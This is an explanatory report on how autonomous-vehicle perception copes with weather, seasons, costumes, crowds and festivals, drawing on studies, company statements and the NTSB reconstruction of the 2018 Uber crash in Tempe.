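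Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in every direction. A film of water fills the gaps and makes the road reflect more like a mirror. Most of the light from the car's headlights then reflects forwards, away from the camera, so the road and its markings look darker at night. Lights ahead also reflect off the road, and a detector can mistake these reflections for another vehicle. A lidar pulse that hits a wet road at a shallow angle mostly bounces onwards too, so the lidar measures fewer points on the road. If the pulse then hits a car and returns by the same route, the lidar places a false point below the road surface. A camera captures only the water's surface, so a deep flood can look like a puddle, and robotaxis have driven into floodwater.

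### How the seasons change a street

Most seasonal changes are covariate shifts. When trees lose their leaves, signs and buildings behind them come into view. A vehicle that locates itself by comparing its surroundings with a map recorded in summer may no longer detect the outlines in that map. Fallen leaves hide markings and kerbs, and snow hides them more completely. White paint on white snow has almost no contrast, while tyre tracks form dark parallel lines that a lane detector may mistake for markings. Snowploughs leave banks that narrow the road and push pedestrians into it. In snow, drivers often follow the tyre tracks instead of the hidden lanes, so the correct path also changes, which is a concept shift.

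The sun is also lower in winter. At 50 degrees north, it stands about 63 degrees above the horizon at midday in late June but only 17 degrees in late December, so the midday shadow of a person 1.8 metres tall lengthens from 0.9 metres to 6 metres. Long shadows create strong edges on the road, and glare can last for much of the day. Winter clothing changes a person's outline too. A hood hides the neck and the sides of the face, and a long coat hides the legs. A detector trained on people in summer clothes may rely on these features.

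Perception systems can learn all of this from recordings, but companies can only make those recordings in the right season. A company that starts collecting data in April may have no snow in its training data until winter.

### What bad weather costs a detector

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested them, without further training, on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. They measured average precision over four classes (car, bus, truck and person). The table gives the range of the five detectors' losses in average precision, and the share of people detected by YOLO11m, which scored best on clear days.

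| Condition | Test images | Loss of average precision | People found by YOLO11m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3,563 | – | 55% |
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 45% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 42% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 47% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 36% |

The night figure depends heavily on a small number of buses and trucks. Each of the four classes counts for a quarter of the average, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars. YOLO11m lost 78% of its average precision on buses and 91% on trucks, but 22% on cars and 35% on people. Its average loss at night was 54% across all four classes and 27% across cars and people alone.

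The result for fog is also doubtful. The clear and adverse images come from different collections, with different roads and cameras, although Mahin and colleagues write that their design isolates the effect of the conditions. The clear test images average 11 cars each and the fog images only 4. Emptier scenes are usually easier, which could hide much of the harm that fog does. YOLO11m did find fewer people in fog. Testing the detectors on ACDC's own clear images would have given a fairer baseline.

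Mahin and colleagues also checked whether confidence matched accuracy. They grouped detections by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. It stayed below 0.03 in all conditions for the three YOLO detectors. For Faster R-CNN, an older design, it rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, and for DETR it rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. DETR had a poor average precision even on clear days (28%), so its training may partly explain its high calibration error. Calibration error covers only the objects that a detector reports, so a detector can have a low error and still miss pedestrians.

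A test-track experiment avoids the problem of mismatched roads. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), published at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, reports an experiment on a road in Virginia where towers produce artificial rain. A car with cameras approached a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian, and the researchers labelled 1,231 images taken from 4 to 250 metres away. The exact intensity of the rain is unclear, because the main paper gives 64 millimetres an hour while its supplement gives two settings of 20 and 40.

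Jiang and colleagues wanted a measure in metres, because average precision does not show how far away a detector stops working. For each image they multiplied the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true one (the area that the boxes share, divided by the area they cover together). The Perception Characteristics Distance is the greatest distance at which this score exceeds a chosen threshold with more than a chosen probability. To calculate it, they fitted a curve to the average score at each distance and estimated how widely the scores scattered around it, so a detector that flickers between high and low scores gets a shorter distance than a steady one. They then averaged the distance over many pairs of thresholds. The results for five detectors, none of which had trained on the track, were as follows, with the range in brackets:

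| Condition | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80 m (60–105) | 22 m (14–27) |
| Rainy day | 61 m (43–87) | 19 m (8–35) |
| Rainy night | 23 m (4–37) | 12 m (5–24) |
| Rainy night with streetlights | 29 m (5–37) | 7 m (3–14) |

By day, rain shortened the average distance for the car by 24%, but the loss was 7% for one detector and 45% for another. A car that reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s² could stop within 80 metres from 92 km/h, 61 metres from 78 km/h and 23 metres from 42 km/h. These speeds are only a rough guide, because the averages include results at very strict thresholds, and a car that brakes for weaker detections would react earlier.

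The choice of measure can change which detector looks best. On the rainy night, the detector DyHead had a slightly higher average precision for the car than GLIP (14.4% against 13.3%), but GLIP had a longer average distance (37 metres against 22).

Jiang and colleagues made no recordings on a clear night, so it is unclear from their data how much of the loss at night came from rain and how much from darkness. They also used only one car and one dummy. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to protect it from the rain, and wore it in the dry runs too to keep the comparison fair, but the poncho made the dummy easier to see. *Perception Characteristics Distance* also tested five networks that trace an object's outline instead of drawing a box, and lists a distance of zero for all five for the pedestrian on the rainy night. This looks suspicious because the box detectors still found the dummy when it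 was close. An error in the reference outlines could explain it.

### Separating weather from season and time of day

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tried to measure the effect of each environmental change separately. They trained networks that convert a camera image directly into steering, without a separate detector, and tested them in VISTA, a simulator that re-renders recordings of real drives as the simulated car steers. They described each environment by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether cars or animals were present. They then changed one, two or three factors at a time and measured how much less often the car completed a run than in the training conditions.

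| Change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Night to day | 67% |
| Autumn to spring | 85% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 29% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81% |

The losses for a change of season probably vary so much because they come from different networks. The autumn-to-spring figure comes from the only autumn-trained network that Mallak and Maalouf describe, which was trained on a single recorded drive. The spring network was trained on five drives and the summer networks on up to 14. Some of the summer networks also used features from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge general collection of images. One of these, which used the foundation model BLIP-2, completed every run in its training conditions,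 98.2% in spring and 96.6% in autumn, so a change of season lowered its completion rate by 2 to 3 percentage points. The 85% loss from autumn to spring is better evidence of the effect of training on one drive than of how much the two seasons differ.

The 7% for rain has a similar weakness. In Mallak and Maalouf's table of success rates, only one test changes dry weather to rain and nothing else. A BLIP-2 network trained in three environments succeeded in 93.1% of those runs, which matches the reported loss. The 31% for night is an average that appears to include much weaker networks. The BLIP-2 network trained in one environment lost only 8% at night, so this study gives little reason to think that night is four times as harmful as rain. Mahin and colleagues provide better evidence that night is worse, because they tested the same five detectors in both conditions.

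Because VISTA replays real drives, a change of weather probably also means a change of road. The BLIP-2 network trained in one environment succeeded in 60.6% of runs in a dry city and 80.7% in a rainy one. Rain is unlikely to make steering easier, so the rainy recordings were probably made on easier roads. Differences between roads could also explain why changing both scene and time reduced performance less than changing either alone, which Mallak and Maalouf attribute partly to city lighting. Their finding that training in winter snow gives the best protection against a single change is also uncertain, because only one environment in their table differs from the winter training conditions in a single factor, with animals in place of cars.

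The evidence that foundation models help is more convincing. With three factors changed, all three networks that used foundation models succeeded in more than 85% of runs, while the networks without them fell below 50%. The best model, BLIP-2, took about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 m/s travels about 70 metres, but two faster models did almost as well.

These figures all come from simulation, which limits how far they apply to real driving. Each run lasted 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or less than seven seconds. The networks learned to follow the road, which they can often do from its edges without recognising what else is on it. A small loss of performance in rain therefore doesn't mean that a detector would find a pedestrian in rain. Mallak and Maalouf acknowledge that their categories are coarse and that their results need checking on real roads.

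### Combining sensors when one of them fails

Weather affects each sensor differently, so most self-driving vehicles combine data from several, a method called sensor fusion. Late fusion merges the finished results from each sensor, such as bounding boxes or distances. Intermediate fusion merges the features that a neural network calculates from each sensor's data, often on a shared grid that represents the road from above.

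The simplest case is two measurements of one distance, x₁ and x₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂. If the errors are independent, the best estimate gives each measurement a weight of one divided by its squared error:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Sensor fusion helps only if the software has an accurate estimate of each sensor's current error. Suppose a camera places a car at 40 metres with an error of 4 metres, and a lidar places it at 42 metres with an error of 0.1 metres. The fused estimate is almost exactly 42 metres. If fog reflects the lidar's pulse from 8 metres away and the software still assumes an error of 0.1 metres, the fused estimate becomes 8.02 metres, which is far worse than the camera's. Most systems reject measurements that disagree strongly with the others, but with two sensors the disagreement alone isn't enough to identify the faulty one.

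*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem in the driving simulator CARLA by corrupting the camera, the lidar or both on 36 routes. The faults included glare, mud on the lens and a blocked sector of the lidar's view. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. With a corrupted camera and an intact lidar, a system that gave both sensors equal weight scored 14.7, while one that used only the corrupted camera scored 18.4. The spread between runs was about 6 points, so the difference may be due to chance, but the intact lidar brought no visible benefit.

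TransFuser, a network that learns how to combine the two sensors, scored 32.1 under the same fault. Its learned weights do not depend directly on whether a sensor is working, and Tao and colleagues raised the score to 42.6 by adding this information. They damaged training images artificially, so they knew which parts were unreliable, and trained the network to estimate how unreliable each part of the view is. The network then reduces the influence of damaged areas, such as the patch blurred by a drop on the lens, and still uses the rest of the image.

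The improvement was similar for a corrupted lidar and larger when both sensors were corrupted. However, the test used the same families of faults as the training, and all of it took place in simulation. Tao and colleagues also give no score for the intact lidar alone when the camera is corrupted, so their results don't show whether switching off the faulty sensor would have worked as well.

Fog is harder to handle than a dirty lens because it impairs cameras and lidar together. If each sensor misses 20% of objects and the misses are independent, both miss the same object 4% of the time. If the same patch of fog causes all the misses, both miss the same object 20% of the time, and the second sensor detects nothing that the first missed. Radar helps because its longer waves pass through fog, but camera-only designs such as Tesla's do without it.

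### Synthetic weather as training data

Labelled recordings of bad weather are scarce, so engineers often add weather to clear images. For fog, they estimate the distance to each pixel, choose A and β, and apply the fog equation. The labels remain correct because the objects have not moved. Mohamed and Huang did this with 270,000 images from a Waymo dataset. They found that varying the fog density reduced the number of images needed. A detector trained on 75% of the images with mixed densities did about as well as one trained on all of them with a single density.

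The gain in real fog was much smaller. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on synthetic fog and then on real foggy images. With the standard settings, this gave worse results than training on the real images alone. When they made each training step ten times larger, so that the network could move further from what it had learned from synthetic fog, average precision was up to 1.17 percentage points higher than with real images alone. People had preferred the synthetic images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons, so images that look realistic to people are not necessarily useful for training.

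Other results are more favourable to synthetic data. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) reviews earlier work in which training on synthetic fog and rain improved results on real scenes. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a network that assigns a class to every pixel was trained on real images of clear conditions and synthetic images of fog, rain, snow and night, without any real images of those adverse conditions. When it was tested on real adverse images, the regions it marked overlapped with the true regions by 78.57% on average, close to the best methods. Part of this performance came from the large pretrained network it was built on. The paper reports that its synthetic data gave a relative improvement of 1.85% on the full test.

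Synthetic weather seems to help most when real examples are missing, and to add little once they are available. One reason is that it usually reproduces only some of the effects of weather. When rain streaks are added to an image of a dry street, the road still looks dry, the lens has no drops on it and the pedestrians carry no umbrellas. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of detecting drones from images, criticises such streaks because they ignore the shape and lighting of the scene, and recommends mixing synthetic with real images. Simulated snow generally appears in the air but not on the cars, although the snow on the cars may have mattered more in Yang and Bos's recordings.

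Synthetic fog can also make objects easier to detect than real fog does. The fog equation multiplies both the contrast between a coat and the road and the noise already in the clear image by exp(−βd), so apart from rounding, the coat stands out from the noise as well as it did before. In real fog, scattered daylight adds photon noise that can hide the coat completely. Engineers can add this noise to the synthetic image. If they don't, the detector may learn to rely on faint differences that a real camera would not record.

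## Costumes, crowds and festivals

A child in a dinosaur suit should still get the label "pedestrian", so a costume is a covariate shift. Halloween also shifts the distribution because more children than usual are out after dark, and they walk in groups in which one child hides another from the sensors. In October 2019 Waymo cited a National Safety Council figure that children are twice as likely to be hit by a car and killed on Halloween as on any other day.

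### Outline, proportions, gait and context

The classical pedestrian detector, which *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) credits to Dalal and Triggs, relies entirely on edges. It divides a tall window of the image into small cells, counts the edge directions in each cell, and multiplies the counts by weights learned from pictures of people. If the weighted sum is high enough, the detector reports a pedestrian. Upright shapes with a narrow top and long vertical sides therefore score well, even when they are not people. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) found that a similar, later detector mistook tree leaves and traffic lights for people.

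By 2017, according to *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), all the best pedestrian detectors were neural networks that learn their own features. Engineers no longer choose which visual cues a detector uses, but they can test which ones matter. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) measured how much more often detectors miss people when an obstacle hides a particular joint. The miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points for hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for eyes, ears and nose. People with hidden legs are often standing behind a car and show less of their bodies, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the legs. They do suggest that detectors would miss fewer people wearing masks than people wearing costumes that cover the lower body.

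An inflatable suit removes most of the wearer's outline by hiding the neck and the gap between the legs. It also makes the wearer look wider relative to their height. A person 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide is 3.4 times as tall as they are wide, while a suit 2.2 metres tall and 1.2 metres wide is only 1.8 times as tall as it is wide. A sheet preserves the person's height but hides the shoulders, arms and legs. A mask changes little unless it is much larger than the head. A carried prop, such as a pair of cardboard wings, adds edges that a human body doesn't have and may cover the torso.

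A detector can use gait, the rhythm of a person's steps, only if it compares several frames. A sheet hides the swing of the legs, and a bulky suit shortens the stride. Most costumes do not hide context, such as a pavement, a crossing or other people nearby. However, if a network has learned to associate people with certain places, context helps it less when children run across front lawns or a crowd fills the road.

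### Detecting that space is occupied

A car can avoid a person without recognising one. Laser pulses bounce off a sheet or an inflatable suit as they do off a wall, so lidar can show that something solid is there even if no class fits. One common method divides the surroundings into small cells and keeps the odds that each is occupied. Every measurement multiplies the odds by

p / (1 − p),

where p is the probability of occupancy that the measurement alone would suggest. If a cell starts at even odds and three independent measurements each suggest 70%, the odds become (0.7 / 0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. Nothing in this calculation depends on what the object is.

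Radar can help too, because dry cloth and cardboard are nearly transparent to waves a few millimetres long. It can measure the moving body inside many costumes, although people return weak echoes and metal foil would block the waves.

An object's class still matters for predicting its motion. A child running at 3 m/s covers 6 metres in two seconds, enough to cross a traffic lane. If the software treats the child as an unknown stationary object, the planner may leave a gap of only a metre. Occupancy methods can also fail. Software that removes lidar points caused by snow or exhaust may also remove those from a thin streamer, and a camera-only system estimates occupied space with a network that learned from examples and may miss objects unlike them.

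### What companies have reported about costumes

In the week of Halloween 2015, Google invited employees' children to its headquarters in Mountain View, California, and asked them to walk around its parked self-driving cars. 9to5Google's *Google takes advantage of Halloween to boost skills of self-driving cars* (2015) quotes the company as saying this gave the sensors and software "extra practice" at recognising children. IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015) describes costumes including an Angry Bird, a papier-mâché Jupiter with legs and a Minecraft character made of painted boxes.

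A Google spokesman told IndustryWeek that the software sorted objects into four classes: pedestrian, cycle, vehicle and other. It predicted what an object would do from its class, speed and direction. With the new data, a car was supposed to recognise a child in a tall pointed hat from movement and basic shape. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015), citing the company's monthly update, reported that Google also wanted the car to drive more cautiously once it had detected a child. The cars were parked during the session, so it produced recordings of unusual shapes but did not test whether the cars would brake.

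In its 2019 post, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, showed camera video from Arizona of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes dancing on a street corner. The company wrote that its system recognises that "there is something strange going on" and proceeds more cautiously. This would be sensible, since the software can slow down without identifying the costumes. Waymo did not explain how the system judged a scene to be strange, and it also promised that its trained drivers would be especially vigilant that week.

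Both accounts come from the companies themselves. They show that engineers were aware of the problem, but neither reports how often the cars missed or misclassified people in costume. Waymo (2026) has since shown a simulated pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, also without giving an error rate. No published study appears to have measured one.

The labels in public driving datasets are of little help in finding images of people in costume. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators searched 423,798 images from eleven such datasets for 90 rare classes. The classes for people include police officers, firefighters, refuse collectors and people with crutches, but not people in costumes or masks. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of driving tests in the simulator CARLA, comes closer by replacing pedestrians with 17 kinds of animal. This tests whether a driving system reacts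 to an unfamiliar shape crossing the road, although a person in an animal suit moves differently from the animal.

Adding varied pedestrians to training data may help camera detectors more than lidar detectors. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) gave computer-generated people many different faces and appearances, which made detection in images more robust. Three-dimensional detectors, however, were sensitive to changes in body geometry, so painting new costumes onto the same body probably would not prepare a lidar detector for a person in an inflatable suit.

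*HitoMi-Cam* (2025) detects people by their clothing instead of their shape. It identifies clothing from how strongly it reflects light at different wavelengths, which in principle could work for someone under a sheet. The method works less well when the background reflects light similarly, and it needs daylight or other ambient light. Its developers have not verified it at night, when most trick-or-treating takes place.

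### A measured effect of clothing

The best measurements of how clothing affects emergency braking come from a test of ordinary cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark track. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports the average reduction in speed for each outfit. The table shows these reductions for two of the cars with low beams, first without street lighting and then with the recommended 20 lux at the crossing.

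| Clothing | Honda CR-V, unlit | Honda CR-V, 20 lux | Mazda CX-5, unlit | Mazda CX-5, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped without hitting the dummy in every trial but one, in which it slowed by more than 80%. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%.

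Road workers wear strips on their limbs because the moving pattern helps drivers recognise a person walking. The Honda and Mazda systems evidently did not benefit from this cue, and David Kidd of IIHS thinks the strips probably confounded their sensors. However, IIHS measured braking, so it cannot tell whether the cars failed to detect the dummy or detected it and rejected it as a false alarm. Some results are also erratic. For white clothing, the Honda slowed by 95% at 10 lux but by only 62% at 20 lux.

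The Subaru's results show that a pedestrian detector can still work when people wear reflective clothing. Its system measures distance with a pair of cameras, which may have helped, but IIHS did not test this. None of the three cars is self-driving, so the percentages are weak evidence of how robotaxis with lidar would perform.

### Differences between children and adults

Detectors miss children more often than adults even without costumes. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that 82% of the methods it examined, including all 24 of the most accurate, had higher miss rates for children. It gives the average difference as "0.04 percentage points", but the correct figure is probably 4 points, with miss rates written as fractions. Miss rates were also higher for women than for men with 72% of the methods, but these differences were not statistically significant.

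*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) confirmed the age difference with eight detectors on four datasets. The miss rate was on average 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and the gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The finding that detectors miss children more often is therefore well supported, but the size of the gap depends strongly on the detector and the images.

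The 2019 study offers two explanations. Children may be scarce in the training data, partly because they are at school during working hours, when much recording takes place. They are also smaller than adults, and they run, play and bend down more. A child 1.15 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres is about as tall in pixels as a 1.75-metre adult at 30 metres. More recordings of children would address the first cause, while the second may call for a sharper camera. Comparing children and adults of equal pixel height would help separate the two causes, though the risk to children depends on the actual miss rate, whatever the cause.

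*Beyond Overall Accuracy* found that detectors miss people standing with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride. People waiting at a crossing often stand this way just before they step into the road.

These studies tested research detectors on camera images. A car with lidar and a tracker gets many chances to detect the same child, so its miss rate per encounter should be lower. But errors in successive frames are correlated, because a child who is too small or unusual for the detector in one frame often remains so in the next.

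### How software loses people in a crowd

In a crowd, people in front hide the legs and torsos of those behind. *CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used test set for measuring this effect. Its training and validation images contain about 470,000 labelled people, and the set averages 22.6 people per image. Each person has one box around the head, another around the visible part of the body and a third around the whole body, including the parts the annotator had to guess.

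Lidar can merge people standing close together into one object. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart, points on a surface 30 metres away are about 10 centimetres apart. A simple program might group all points within 40 centimetres of each other. Two people 20 centimetres apart then become a single cluster, perhaps 1.2 metres wide, which looks too wide for a pedestrian. A smaller grouping distance would separate them, but it could break one person into pieces at 100 metres, where the points are 35 centimetres apart. Modern lidar networks depend less on a fixed distance, but they still have to find a separate centre for each person.

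A further loss occurs after detection. Many networks propose several boxes for the same object, so a program removes the duplicates using non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose overlap ratio with it (shared area divided by combined area) exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

If one person stands partly behind another, their boxes might each be 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, with one 30 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 70 × 200 = 14,000 pixels and together cover 2 × 20,000 − 14,000 = 26,000, so their overlap ratio is 14,000 / 26,000, or about 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, the program deletes one of the boxes, even though the network had correctly detected both people.

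For boxes of this size, a threshold of 0.5 deletes any neighbour less than 33 pixels away, while a threshold of 0.7 deletes only those less than about 18 pixels away. The higher threshold also leaves more duplicates. A second box for the same person, offset by 20 pixels, has an overlap ratio of 0.67, so it remains and appears as an extra pedestrian.

The car will usually still brake for the person whose box remains. The danger comes when the other person steps away from the group. A new box then appears, but the tracker takes several frames to estimate that person's speed, leaving the planner less time to react.

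One solution is to compare heads. In the example, each head might be 25 pixels wide, so two heads 30 pixels apart do not overlap. *Double Anchor R-CNN for Human Detection in a Crowd* (2019) used CrowdHuman's head boxes together with the boxes for visible body parts. It also selected crowded images from two other datasets by looking for pairs of people whose boxes overlapped by more than 0.5, because the usual threshold would reduce each of these pairs to one box.

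*Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) reports that, in a test with roadside lidar, raising the duplicate-removal threshold for pedestrians from 0.3 to 0.7 increased average precision over all classes from 7.5% to 43.0%. With duplicate removal switched off, average precision was 3.8%. The paper attributes the gain to keeping detections of people standing less than a metre apart, which the lower threshold had deleted.

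That explanation is incomplete. The paper's 0.7-metre square boxes overlap by more than 0.3 only if their centres are within about 38 centimetres, which is closer than most people stand to each other. If the average gives its three classes equal weight, better results for pedestrians alone could raise it by at most 33 percentage points, but it rose by 35. Misplaced boxes probably contributed, since the paper also found that many pedestrian boxes were off-centre. A looser threshold leaves several boxes for each person, one of which may be accurate enough to count.

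Newer detectors based on queries avoid the threshold because they do not need duplicate removal, which, according to *CrowdQuery* (2025), detectors based on boxes or key points usually do. A query is a set of numbers that the network refines until it describes one object. During training, each labelled person is matched with a single query, and any other query that reports the same person counts as an error, so the network learns to avoid duplicates. Early query-based detectors struggled in crowds. *CrowdQuery* adds an estimate of how crowded each part of the scene is, and works with both images and three-dimensional data.

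*Order Matters* (2026) gives current results on CrowdHuman. Adding duplicate removal to query-based detectors with a threshold of 0.7 lowered their average precision by 0.1 to 0.3 points, and thresholds of 0.8 or 0.9 typically raised it by 0.1 to 0.2. The paper's own method suppresses competing queries inside the network and gained 0.8 to 1.1 points without any threshold. The differences are small because these detectors produce few duplicates to begin with. CrowdHuman's images also come mainly from web searches, so the results may not carry over to a car's cameras at night. (From a drone overhead, people overlap less but cover fewer pixels.)

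### Decorations, fireworks and closed streets

Festival decorations can produce the opposite error, in which a car detects a person who isn't there. Braking systems detect the dummies in IIHS tests as pedestrians, so a mannequin in the road should be able to trigger braking too. A camera may detect a figure printed on a banner as a person, but lidar shows that the figure is flat. *SearchAD* labels statues of cows, deer and horses separately from the live animals but has no class for mannequins. Companies do not publish how often their cars brake for such figures. Clothing printed to deceive detectors is a separate problem because it is a deliberate attack.

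Fireworks combine glare with smoke, which scatters light much as fog does but drifts in patches. On 4 July 2026, two Waymo cars drove over fireworks in San Francisco. An empty one caught fire after driving over what the company called a small firework, according to CBS News' *Waymo looking into vehicles driving over fireworks in San Francisco*. WSOC-TV's *Waymo cars drive over lit fireworks on July 4, company investigates* (2026) quotes Rose Peterson, one of the passengers in the other car, as saying that it pulled up to a four-way stop where a man was setting off a firework in the road, and then started driving.

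Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* describes a video in which the second car tips over the firework, which then shoots projectiles at cars, homes and bystanders. Waymo said nobody reported an injury in either incident. It has not published the sensor data, so the cause is unknown. The software may have missed the firework, because a small tube returns few laser pulses and a filter may remove points from sparks and smoke. Or it may have detected an object but treated it as safe to drive over, which would be an error of classification or planning.

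The traffic jam that evening had different causes. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck around the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, after more than 100,000 people gathered for the fireworks. Some of the cars ran out of power and had to be towed. Waymo blamed heavy traffic and unplanned road closures. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) adds that many people lost mobile phone service. Phil Koopman, a researcher on autonomous vehicles, told the station that a car without communications cannot get remote help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once. None of these problems requires a perception error, because a car can correctly detect every vehicle around it and still be blocked by traffic.

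Festivals are rare, but most have a date and place known in advance. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that in October 2026 San Francisco barred Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, from a large area around its Fleet Week events because of what happened in July. The city already did this for other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival. Such bans temporarily narrow the vehicles' operational design domain, but they can't cover a firework that someone lights at an ordinary junction.

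Temporary closures are difficult for driverless cars because a barrier can apply to some drivers and not others. On 20 September 2026, a driverless Waymo entered a street in Denver where vendors were setting up a farmers' market. The organiser, Nicole Jarman, told Denver7 that her staff had moved the barricades aside for vendors and that the car followed the vendors' traffic (*Driving up reaction, Waymo goes around barricade into South Pearl Farmers Market*). *Driverless Waymo rolls through Denver farmers market* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that a "Road Closed" sign stood on one side of the street while the other side remained open.

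The Daily Beast's *Vendors Stunned as Driverless Waymo Goes Rogue at Market* describes the car driving slowly and stopping when it detected people nearby. This suggests that the car detected pedestrians correctly but did not recognise that the opening was only for vendors. Market staff said they had to usher it out, while Waymo said its system recognised the situation and manoeuvred out, according to TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026).

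Evidence about parades is thinner. Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened when a driverless Waymo drove into a Denver farmers market?* (2026) mentions a Waymo that stalled during a California parade in December 2025 and held up traffic for 45 minutes, but gives no cause.

Vandalism should be counted separately from cases where the software misinterprets what its sensors record. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police believe one man threw eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times after the service opened in September 2026. Egg on a camera can block its view, but the number of attacks doesn't measure how often the software makes such errors.

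## Rare road situations and the steps from detection to response

When a robotaxi drives over a firework or into a closed street, bystanders see only where the car went. An error at any stage between the sensors and the brakes can produce the same outcome, and each stage needs a different correction. Suppose a mattress slides off a trailer on a motorway in front of a self-driving car. The car can fail at five points:

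| Point of failure | What happens with the mattress |
|---|---|
| 1. Detection | The software reports nothing in the lane. |
| 2. Classification | The software reports an object but labels it a plastic bag, which is safe to drive over. |
| 3. Tracking or prediction | The label is right, but the software predicts that the mattress will stay on the trailer. |
| 4. Action | The prediction is right, but the planner only slows down and drives over the mattress. |
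| 5. Fallback | The planner finds no safe path, and the car stops in the fast lane with no way of getting help. |

Errors carry over from one stage to the next, so finding the first one requires the software's recorded outputs, which companies rarely publish. The evidence on the best-known cases therefore ranges from a federal investigation with access to the recordings to brief news summaries. Recall filings fall in between, because manufacturers must describe a defect to the regulator, NHTSA, in a Part 573 report, but they write the description themselves.

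### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recorded data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away.

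The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded under the old label. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so after most changes the software predicted that the object would stay where it was.

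| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
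| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

Herzberg was walking across the lanes, but the software did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a person moves 2.8 metres in two seconds, so the discarded positions were enough to show that something was crossing the road, whatever its label. The software could predict that an object would cross away from a crosswalk only if it continually classified the object as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider jaywalking pedestrians.

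Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let the deceleration increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its speed of 20 m/s (45 mph). It was about 48 metres away when the software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle, so a correct prediction even at that point would have left just enough room to stop.

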